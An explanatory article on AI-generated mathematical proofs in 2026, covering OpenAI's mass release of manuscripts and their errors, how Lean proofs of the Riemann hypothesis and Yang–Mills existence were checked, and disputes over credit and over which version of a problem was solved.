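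OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the statement that accompanied the release, gives more information than most such announcements. The company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning, statistics on the problems it had attempted and estimates of the computing power it had used. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a version of OpenAI's chatbot designed for hard questions. OpenAI also set up procedures for revising and citing the papers and promised to add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. It had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study on how to release the results. OpenAI did not release the model, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported objections to that.

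### The sign error and the later corrections

Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the first withdrawals came less than 24 hours after publication. OpenAI attributed all three to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. One of the three concerned Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, which are a test case for the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay problems.

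A wrong sign can invalidate an argument because many proofs depend on two terms cancelling. Suppose a construction works only if some quantity is zero, and the author calculates it as 3 − 3. If the second term should have had a plus sign, the quantity is 6 and the construction fails. Even if a paper that relies on this construction makes no mistakes of its own, it proves its theorem only on the assumption that the construction exists. The theorem could still be true, and someone might find another way to construct what the proof requires.

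The three withdrawals amount to one mistake because the papers share a construction. The release had almost two papers per family, and an error in a shared construction undermines every paper that relies on it. A reader who treats such papers as independent evidence will be too confident while the construction seems sound, and too pessimistic about the model once an error is found.

Liu reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen manuscripts within days. In his November notes, he mentions no further withdrawals but describes eleven OpenAI preprints in which the checking agent OSVerify found mistakes.

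| Outcome | Manuscripts | Share of 722 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdrew it | 3 | 0.4% |
| OpenAI revised it within days | 14 | 1.9% |
| OSVerify found a mistake that experts confirmed | 11 | 1.5% |

Some of the eleven may also be among the fourteen revised manuscripts, so the documented total is between 17 and 28, or about 2% to 4% of the release. That total does not show how many of the other manuscripts anyone has read closely. Some revisions may have only improved the wording or added a citation.

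### Eleven preprints, eleven mistakes

OSVerify uses one AI agent to suggest possible errors and another to test each suggestion. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, applied it to eleven OpenAI preprints, each of which claimed to solve a central problem in an area of mathematics. The preprints' subjects included the Kakeya problem in four dimensions and the quantum geometric Langlands programme. OSVerify found a nontrivial mathematical mistake in each preprint, and OpenAI's internal models had missed all of these mistakes. Nie and colleagues built the system, so they had an interest in its finding errors, but human experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions of all eleven papers remained valid after revision.

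The first of these results suggests that mistakes were much more common in the release than the small number of withdrawals implies. If three quarters of the manuscripts contained a nontrivial mistake, eleven chosen at random would all contain one only about 4% of the time, so the true share is probably higher. By the same arithmetic, if only three quarters of the main conclusions were right, eleven chosen at random would all survive about 4% of the time.

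Nie and colleagues picked papers on central problems rather than a random sample. These papers may be longer and more error-prone than the rest, but OpenAI may also have checked its most prominent results more carefully, which would make their conclusions more reliable than average. The eleven papers are good evidence that a manuscript in the release can easily contain an error, but weaker evidence that the typical theorem in the release is true.

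A proof can still be wrong after one error has been found and repaired. Liu describes an AI-assisted manuscript by Q. Tang on a conjecture of Joel Kamnitzer. GPT-6 Pro wrote the proof, Codex reviewed it, and OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it, and three more reviews by OpenAI's systems found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error, which invalidated the proof.

### When the proof is wrong but the theorem is true

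A faulty proof of a true theorem can be evidence of great mathematical ability or of almost none. Many open problems are yes-or-no questions, so a system that guessed would be right about half the time, and one that always sided with expert opinion would probably do better. A correct answer therefore shows little unless much of the argument is also correct. The unit-distance disproof was more impressive partly because the model contradicted the prevailing opinion with a valid argument.

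The best measure of a flawed proof is how much work it takes to repair. If an author forgets to assume that a number is positive and one extra line fixes the proof, the author has still solved the problem. If a central lemma is false and replacing it requires a new idea, whoever finds that idea deserves a large share of the credit. Wiles's gap was of this harder kind. Gowers's way of measuring difficulty would work here too. The shorter the hint an expert needs to complete the proof, the more of the problem the model has solved.

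Who makes the repair also matters. If specialists have to find the error and supply the missing argument, the original system did not solve the problem alone. But if another AI system can do both, the two systems together are more capable than the first draft suggests. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify has pointed out possible errors in some mathematical papers and suggested repairs. The mistakes in OpenAI's preprints are therefore clearer evidence of a weakness in the company's checking than of a limit on what AI can prove.

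The main conclusions of all eleven preprints held up, but none of the preprints contained a complete and correct proof as posted. As with the invented Tarrant's conjecture, a forecaster's score therefore depends on whether the forecast was worded to cover the conclusions or the posted proofs.

A proof that fails and is never repaired is different. The withdrawn manuscripts gave readers no good reason to believe their theorems, even if later work shows that the theorems are true, so it is fair to count them as failures. But these failures don't show that the theorems are false.

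### Who should find the mistakes

OpenAI had a reasonable case for publishing before every proof was certain. It warned readers that some results might have problems, kept a public record of changes, and promised to act on feedback. Mathematicians also post preprints before referees have read them, then correct or withdraw them when someone finds an error. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture first appeared as preprints. If OpenAI had held back every result without a Lean proof, mathematicians would have had to wait for many that may well be right.

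The critics object mainly to the number of papers and to how hard they are to read. The mathematician Melissa Lee writes in *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026) that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems in the release and tried to read the solution. He told her that if he had received the paper as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Lee also asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol about the release, and its answer described at least one of the prominent results as a serious hallucination. This is weak evidence against the result, since chatbots make mistakes about mathematics too, but it shows that a reader who cannot follow the paper cannot rely on a quick AI review either.

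Even at one week per manuscript, a specialist would need about 15 years of full-time work to read all 722. Producing the 372 families took computing power equivalent to about 1,100 hours of ChatGPT Pro, or less than seven weeks of continuous use on one account. A mathematician has usually spent months on a preprint and can answer questions about it, which limits how many unchecked papers one person can ask others to read, but an AI system doesn't have this limit.

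Three weeks before the release, Henry Cohn had warned that publishing AI-generated solutions without verifying them could irresponsibly shift a great deal of work onto the research community. Liu asks people not to advertise a result before checking it carefully, because an AI system writes just as fluently when it is wrong. The comparison with ordinary preprints therefore supports OpenAI's view that an error is not shameful, but it does not justify leaving others to find the error. Readers were warned that errors were likely, but they were not told where to look.

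OpenAI has promised clearer writing and better citations in future releases. It also plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes on major results produced by AI, which could pay for some of the work of understanding those results.

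## Announcements with a machine-checked proof

Outsiders can verify a machine-checked proof without most of the reading that a prose proof requires. In the second half of 2026, this shortened the verification lag for several famous problems to about a day.

| Result | Announced (2026) | Form of check | Time to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian conjecture is false in three dimensions | July | Isabelle | Within a day |
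| Local smoothing conjecture | 26 October | Lean | Lean proof came with the announcement |
| Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | 26 October | Lean and a committee of five experts | Within 30 days |
| Riemann hypothesis | 20 November | Lean | 1 day |
| VP ≠ VNP | 23 November | Lean | Lean proofs came with the announcements |
| Exotic four-dimensional spheres exist | 4 December | Lean | Lean proof came with the papers |

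The Riemann proof also came with its Lean code, and the day in the table is the time outsiders took to check it.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is that if a map is defined by polynomials and its Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant, then it has an inverse that is also defined by polynomials. The determinant measures how much the map stretches areas or volumes near each point. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1 everywhere, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it.

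Levent Alpöge's counterexample, which he found with Claude Fable 5, is a map of degree 7 in three dimensions. According to Liu, the determinant is constant, but the map sends different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. The counterexample also refutes the conjecture in every higher dimension, because one can add coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. The two-dimensional case, which interests experts most, is still open. The lag was short mainly because this kind of counterexample is easy to check. Anyone can expand the determinant, see that everything except a constant cancels, and substitute the points into the map.

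The other results in the table have long proofs, so formal checking saved much more time. The local smoothing conjecture, from 1991, limits how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) announced a proof of it, which the company's model found on 18 October and which had a Lean version a day later. 王 notes that the proof also settles Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, which is about how small a region can be and still fit a needle pointing in every direction.

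Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day, each with a Lean version. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. It concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 30 × 30 matrix, both are sums of about 2.7 × 10³² products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow shortcuts that reduce the work to thousands of steps. VP ≠ VNP means that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, so the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size.

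An exotic sphere is a space that can be matched with an ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly. Mathematicians have known of exotic spheres in seven dimensions since 1956, but the four-dimensional case remained open until an OpenAI model constructed examples. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) reports that the main result has a Lean proof. The result disproves the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions but does not affect Perelman's theorem, which concerns three dimensions.

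### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann zeta function takes a complex number s. If the real part of s is above 1, its value is 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other s except 1. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part ½. If true, this would give the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

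The Riemann hypothesis is now proved. Alpöge released the proof on 20 November 2026 as a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no conventional paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

It was reasonable to be sceptical at first. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, points out that claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. The mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another claimed proof the same day, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours.

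*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines Alpöge and Claude's argument. Each zero of the zeta function adds a wave to a certain weighted count of the primes up to x, and the wave's height is roughly x^β, where β is the zero's real part. The hard part of the proof shows that suitable combinations of such counts stay below roughly √x throughout ranges of x that start arbitrarily far out. A zero with real part above ½ would eventually push them higher, so no such zero exists. Apart from the zeros at −2, −4 and so on, each zero with real part β is paired by symmetry with one of real part 1 − β, so there are no others to the left of ½ either.

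The bound on the prime counts comes from chains of theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A chain has about √x links, or about a thousand when x is a million.

### How outsiders checked the Riemann proof

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof: whether the formal statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a fault in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities used these questions as their criteria.

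Checking the statement was unusually easy because Mathlib already contained it. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is ½. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so the values of −2(n + 1) are −2, −4, −6 and so on. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but a function in Lean has a value at every input. Loeffler and Stoll published their account of this formal statement sixteen months before the proof, so nobody had adjusted the statement to suit it.

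A dishonest author could still have supplied an altered copy of Mathlib. Sutherland compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official versions and found them byte-for-byte identical. He then listed the axioms that the main theorems use and found only three, all standard in Lean. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets authors treat equivalent objects as one.

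Sutherland also ran a series of checks on the proof itself, which finished on the day of the release:

| Time on 20 November (UTC) | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 16:43 | Compile all 175,187 files | No errors |
| 18:17 | Replay every file through Lean's own kernel | All accepted |
| 19:05 | Check the exported proof with nanoda | Accepted |
| 21:19 | Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted |
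| 21:55 | Check every file with lean4lean | All accepted |

In a kernel replay, the kernel checks the compiled proof again without relying on the software that produced it. The exported proof is a 61.6-gigabyte list that contains no program to run, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with the check. Five files at first exceeded lean4lean's limit on the number of steps but passed once Sutherland raised it. The older versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they could not process one type of definition in it.

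By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the library and obtained the same exported file. Two separate tools confirmed that its main theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. At 13:55 UTC on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they all finished without errors on 21 November. He had also searched the source files for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption. Both he and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic tool, and Claude had helped to write the proof. The kernels determined the results and anyone can repeat the checks, so the process is less circular than it may seem.

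On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a much shorter Lean proof of the same statements. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original, and an edition meant for reading has 300,000. Rubinstein checked the compact edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. The shorter proof is easier to study, and far more people can now run the check.

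The evidence that the proof is correct is about as strong as mathematics can provide, but there is less evidence that the model worked autonomously. Torres cites a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof therefore shows what a strong mathematician and a model can do together.

### The Yang–Mills existence proof

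In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills published equations that generalise those of electromagnetism. Quantum versions of these equations now describe most of the known forces of nature, but nobody had constructed the quantum theory in four dimensions with full mathematical rigour. The Clay Mathematics Institute's problem has two parts:

- Existence: show that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions.
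- Mass gap: show that its lightest particle has a mass above zero, so that every state other than empty space has at least some fixed amount of energy.

The question of mass is as old as the theory. 王 retells Yang's recollection that the equations seemed to predict a massless charged particle, which doesn't exist in nature. Yang and Mills published anyway because they found the theory beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier but didn't publish them.

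On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had proved existence. The announcement also included the local smoothing proof and a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about the minimum time computers need to solve certain puzzles. OpenAI gave each result to a group of outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to understand and verify the proof, explain it, trace the earlier work behind it and decide how to release it.

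David Gross, who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics, chaired the Yang–Mills group, whose other members were Michael Douglas, Arthur Jaffe, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe had helped write the Clay Mathematics Institute's official description of the problem, so he was well placed to judge whether a formal statement matched it. *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, from KITP, the Santa Barbara institute where Gross works, describes a broader claim that also covers the theory of quarks and gluons and possible completions of the Standard Model of particle physics.

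The committee first kept the material private. On 3 November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the Lean definitions agreed with those that physicists and mathematicians use, and whether the formal proof matched the prose version. They hoped to release the Lean code the following week. Mathematicians objected to waiting for a proof they could not see. On 5 November, Lausson (2026) reported in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* that the 1,147-page prose version would come out after the Lean code. The Lean code went onto GitHub on 10 November, fifteen days after the announcement, but Lausson (2026) noted in *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* that part of the material was still missing.

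Douglas and colleagues gave their findings on this first submission in a statement of 25 November. OpenAI had named a formal theorem for judging its claim. The committee found the original version "a bit too weak", because proving it did not guarantee that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. It then wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed, so existence is proved. The mass gap, the other half of the Clay problem, was still open in late November.

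A theorem would be too weak in this way if its formal statement were only that some quantum field theory in four dimensions satisfies the usual axioms. A theory of particles that never interact would be enough to prove it, and physicists constructed such theories long ago. The kernel would correctly accept the proof, but the theorem would establish nothing specific to Yang–Mills theory. To exclude such cases, someone who knows which properties define a Yang–Mills theory has to check that the formal statement requires them.

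The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. This omission weakens the evidence for how much of the proof was new, but not the proof itself. If earlier researchers had already built most of the construction, the model deserves less credit for originality than the headline suggested, though completing it was still a major achievement.

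Douglas and colleagues saw the weak theorem and the missing credits as a good reason to hold such results for a short, fixed period, so that an assessment can accompany them. Their critics could cite the Riemann proof, which many people checked in a day because everyone had the files, but experts had already examined the statement it used. The Yang–Mills definitions needed expert scrutiny first, which took most of the month. Publishing the files immediately, with a warning, would have let more experts help.

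The committee eventually conceded to its critics that the group applying a hold policy should not be the one to set it, though its members still favoured a short hold. Until physicists agree on a policy, the committee will not delay releases. On 25 November it published all the remaining OpenAI material it held, marked as unassessed, with a list of the problems it already knew about.

### What a checker leaves open

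The problem in the Yang–Mills case was whether the formal statement matched the intended one, which no kernel can check. A person has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, and the amount of reading varies greatly. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, a map of Alpöge's library, shows that two short files contain everything claimed in the release. Buzzard notes on Xena that a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions.

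Sometimes a proof is evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that the company stated the classification of finite simple groups correctly. The classification is a complete list, so a mistake in defining any group on it would almost certainly make the theorem false, and Lean would not have accepted a proof. This reasoning fails for a theorem like Yang–Mills existence, where a definition that is too loose makes the theorem easier to prove, so a proof is only weak evidence that the definition is right.

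Alpöge's library also proves a generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. Mathlib had no statement of it, so the release included its own, which covers zeros with real part strictly between 0 and 1. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* explains that "strictly" matters because some of these functions have a column of zeros with real part exactly 0, and including them would have made the statement false. Rubinstein's verification page explains why the release's versions match what number theorists mean.

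A formal theorem can also be correct but weaker than the result in the paper. One paper in OpenAI's October release claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960. Buzzard reports that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is a corollary from the paper. He calls the corollary an impressive result, but only the prose proof supports the full conjecture. In November he wrote that nobody had yet systematically checked many of the October papers against his four questions, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

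Added axioms are easier to detect, because Lean can list them. An author may have an honest reason to add one, such as assuming a published theorem that nobody has formalised yet. The result then depends on that theorem being right. But if an axiom contradicts Lean's other rules, an author can use it to prove anything, including 0 = 1. For the Riemann proof, the list showed that the main theorems rest on no unproved results.

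The prose that accompanies a formal proof can contain errors. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published *Ten advances*, which presented results on ten open problems, each with a Lean proof. One of its printed lemmas has a condition reversed. As an invented example, suppose a lemma holds for every number above 100 but the paper says "below 100". The theorem in Lean would be unaffected, because Lean checks only the formal proof. But a reader who relied on the printed lemma could apply it where it is false, and a referee who checked only the prose would be right to reject the argument. Researchers have also disputed who deserves credit for some of the paper's ideas.

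If the prose and the Lean code disagree, readers should trust the code. This is difficult because most mathematicians learn from prose and relatively few read Lean fluently.

### The objection from understanding

Alpöge's release contained almost no prose, so it avoided any conflict between prose and code. But the lack of prose left it open to an objection by the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede, who hold that a proof must be intelligible to count as a proof.

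This view rests on the idea that a proof is an argument that lets a trained person see why a theorem is true. By that definition, a text that nobody can follow isn't a proof, even if every step is valid. When a kernel accepts such a text, people gain an excellent reason to believe the theorem, much as they would from a witness who has never been wrong, but they still can't see why it is true. On this account, mathematicians knew on 21 November that the Riemann hypothesis was true but did not yet have a proof of it.

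Many mathematicians share the concern behind the objection. Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" well enough to regenerate the result from the idea. He can tell without a calculator that 131 × 137 is not four million, because the product of two odd numbers cannot be even. Steven Strogatz predicted on the radio programme Science Friday that computers would soon produce impressive and correct mathematics that people will not understand. Emily Riehl agreed that an oracle which only sorted true theorems from false ones would not satisfy mathematicians.

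But a proof that disappoints mathematicians can still be a proof. The Lean library meets Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of formal statements that follow from one another. Mathematical practice also only partly supports the objection. Liu recalls that Appel and Haken's 1976 computer-assisted proof of the four colour theorem started a long debate about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof. Mathematicians still came to treat the theorem as established. A defender of the objection can reply that Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only a finite list of cases to the computer. Alpöge, by contrast, had not mastered all the mathematics in his proof when he released it.

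The disagreement is then about whether somebody must have understood a proof or only be able to understand it. Under the stricter requirement, a text could oddly become a proof months after its publication, even if it hadn't changed. The looser requirement is easier to defend, but the Riemann proof probably meets it. Each step in the library is open to inspection, and specialists can already explain the argument's outline. The proof is difficult because it is long and broad, and the shorter version greatly reduced the length within five days.

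Rubinstein has begun a guide in the style of classical number theory, written with the help of three AI systems. A 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The readable proof was therefore still incomplete two days after the announcement, although the formal proof was complete. According to Torres, Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

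De Toffoli and Duede's objection therefore gives no reason to doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it does affect when a problem counts as solved, and therefore how to word a forecast. A forecast that a proof checker would accept a proof of the hypothesis by November 2026 would have come true, but a forecast that mathematicians would understand by then why it is true would not.

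## Known results, easier versions and disputed credit

A proof can be correct and still achieve less than its announcement suggests. Somebody may have solved the problem or supplied the main idea years earlier, or the developer may have solved only the easiest of several versions of the problem.

### Ten Erdős problems in October 2025

Thomas Bloom's website marks each Erdős problem as open or solved. In October 2025 OpenAI researchers used GPT-5 to look for papers that solved problems marked as open. Their description of the results changed from one post to the next:

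1. Sébastien Bubeck praised GPT-5's literature search. It had discovered that problem 339, which the site listed as open, had a published solution about twenty years old.
2. Mark Sellke wrote that he and Mehtaab Sawhney had used thousands of GPT-5 queries to find solutions to ten problems "listed as open", and partial progress on eleven more.
3. Kevin Weil, the vice president in charge of OpenAI for Science, wrote that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", which he called "open for decades". Other OpenAI researchers repeated the claim.
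4. Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found papers that solved the problems, and he simply hadn't known about them.
5. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote "This is embarrassing". Yann LeCun of Meta joked that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype.
6. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

Nusca (2025) had recounted the whole episode in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* by the morning of Monday 20 October.

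Bloom explained that "open" on his site "only means I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it", so a problem listed as open there was not necessarily "previously unsolved". The phrase "found solutions" made the change from "listed as open" to "previously unsolved" easy to miss, because it can mean finding a published solution or working out a new one. The Decoder points out that Bubeck knew what GPT-5 had contributed and used the ambiguous phrase anyway. Each solution was in a published paper, so opening one of them before posting would have been enough to prevent the mistake.

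GPT-5 had still done something useful, because a paper can settle an Erdős question without mentioning him. Suppose he asked about sets of whole numbers in which no two members add up to a third, and a graph theorist later proved the answer as a lemma about colouring networks. A keyword search for Erdős's terms would miss the paper, but a model that recognises the same question in different words could find it. According to The Decoder, this helps most where the literature is scattered or its terminology is inconsistent. Terence Tao thought at the time that AI's most immediate promise in mathematics was to save mathematicians this kind of tedious work.

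That was a fair description of the models of 2025. Seven months later, however, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, so people who had concluded from the embarrassment that AI could only look up existing solutions to Erdős problems were also soon proved wrong.

### Erdős problem 397

In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced its own proofs for several Erdős problems, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, formalised them in Lean. One of these, problem 397, concerns the numbers C(2n, n), which count the ways to choose n things out of 2n. Erdős asked whether there are only finitely many cases in which a product of some of these numbers equals a product of different ones.

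The answer is no. For any whole number a above 1, let c = 8a² + 8a + 1. Then:

**C(2a, a) × C(4a + 4, 2a + 2) × C(2c, c) = C(2a + 2, a + 1) × C(4a, 2a) × C(2c + 2, c + 1)**

With a = 2, the first two numbers on the left are 6 and 924, whose product is 5,544. The first two on the right are 20 and 70, whose product is 1,400. The left product is 3.96 times the right one. The remaining number on the right, C(100, 50), is exactly 3.96 times the remaining number on the left, C(98, 49), so the two sides are equal. Every larger a gives another solution.

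Liu reports that the problem turned out to be the third question on the first day of China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Lean could not have revealed this, because it checks whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new. The model may have solved the problem independently, or its training text may have included a solution. Either way, solving an exam problem set for teenagers is weak evidence of research ability.

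Other problems in the same batch really were open. Liu gives problem 728 as an example, but calls it minor and says known methods were enough to solve it.

### Missing credit in "Ten advances"

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 were new theorems, and all had Lean proofs, although one printed lemma had a condition reversed. But specialists objected to how OpenAI had presented two of the results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* describes both cases.

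One result improves the best estimate of how densely balls can fill a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. Steven Miller of Yeshiva University said the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. He called this effectively plagiarism and said it pointed to research misconduct.

The other result is that a non-sofic group exists. A group is a collection of operations that one can combine and undo, such as shifts of the number line by whole steps. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of it with as few errors as one likes. The group of shifts is sofic because small shifts behave like rotations of a clock face with a million hours. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is sofic.

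The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he and his colleagues traced its key step to a combination of ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, more generously called the result "creative and at the same time elementary".

OpenAI had said in its press release that the ten problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". The 2019 paper was only seven years old, and Fournier-Facio argued that the two papers showed people had not been stuck. OpenAI later changed the wording. Its spokesperson said that the company took responsibility for the correctness of the results, met the standards expected of human mathematicians and would make small updates to the paper. Most of this reply did not address the critics' objection, which was about the missing credit.

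There is good evidence that OpenAI gave too little credit, because anyone can compare the papers, but much weaker evidence of deliberate misconduct. Fournier-Facio blamed the company's publicity department and thought its mathematicians had done their best to attribute the ideas. A language model can also reuse an argument from its training text without any record of its source, so a developer that wants to give proper credit has to search for sources separately. The Yang–Mills committee later found a similar omission.

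Liu adds that some researchers suspected key ideas had come from their own unpublished work. Readers can't check this by comparing published papers. The same suspicion arose a month later over a much more famous problem.

### The forced Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. In suitable units, for a fluid of constant density:

**∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p = Δu + f**

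Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point and p is its pressure. The term Δu represents viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed, and f is any outside force, such as gravity. The term (u · ∇)u appears because a moving fluid carries its own motion along with it. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, states that the fluid can't be compressed. Mathematicians want to know whether a flow that starts smooth can blow up, meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

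OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company's agents found a blow-up. OpenAI gave separate groups of agents different versions of the question, along with some easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems in about 50 hours, showing that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Staff used Codex to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them to others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents, which exchanged 2.7 million messages. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", more than the outside estimate of about one million.

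The human contribution was mostly management. People chose the problems, moved agents between them and replaced the model with a better-trained version during the run, but OpenAI says the later prompts drew on the agents' own findings.

Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, two mathematicians at Fudan University, rewrote the first half of the proof for human readers. The idea of the whole proof is roughly this:

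1. Take a vortex that tightens and stretches along its axis, so that its speed becomes infinite at time 1. This flow does not satisfy the equations without an additional force.
2. The required force also becomes infinite, so it can't serve as f, which has to stay smooth.
3. Add rapid pulses to the flow. Their velocities average out to zero, but (u · ∇)u multiplies the velocity by its own rate of change, and such products need not average out. In the same way, cos x has an average of 0 and cos² x an average of ½. With the right pulses, this leftover effect cancels the infinite part of the force.
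4. The remainder is smooth, and becomes f.

In November, Lei and Ren (2026) gave their own complete proof in *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*. In it, the maximum speed grows at least slightly more than tenfold each time the time left before blow-up falls to a hundredth of its previous value. Near the point of blow-up, the force approaches zero faster than any power of the distance to that point.

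Bastounis and colleagues reported a mismatch between OpenAI's Lean proof, which has about 230,000 lines, and the written argument. The mismatch matters less now because Lei and Ren's self-contained proof is a second reason to believe the theorem.

### Whether OpenAI solved an easier problem

Charles Fefferman of Princeton wrote the official description of the Clay problem. It offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them counts as a solution:

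| Statement | Space | Outside force | What the solver must prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Unbounded | None | Every smooth start leads to a smooth flow for all time |
| B | Repeats periodically | None | Every smooth start leads to a smooth flow for all time |
| C | Unbounded | A smooth force is allowed | At least one flow breaks down |
| D | Repeats periodically | A smooth force is allowed | At least one flow breaks down |

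OpenAI proved C and D. The solver may choose a force in C and D, so they are not the opposites of A and B. A blow-up without any force would disprove A and also prove C, since zero is a smooth force, but a blow-up that needs a force proves C and leaves A undecided.

In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett quotes Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago, who agrees that OpenAI settled the Clay problem but says it left "the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations" unsolved. Most specialists want to know whether a fluid can blow up through its own motion, without an outside force. Howlett calls the outside force a loophole in the problem's official wording.

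On 17 September three mathematicians posted a proof that OpenAI's method cannot work without a specially designed force. Lei and Ren describe a theorem of this kind by Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol, which shows that certain tightening vortices stay smooth if the force is analytic in space. An analytic function's values in one small region determine it everywhere. Zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic. OpenAI's construction uses the freedom of a force that is only smooth, which can be zero in one region and increase gradually from zero in another.

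There is also a good case on the other side. Diego Córdoba, who had worked on forced flows for years, told Howlett that every known fluid is under some outside force. Lei and Ren show that the force can be as weak as one likes if the fluid is already moving at the start, so the blow-up does not depend on a strong force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* quotes Fefferman, who knew best what his description was meant to allow, as "thrilled that the problem was solved".

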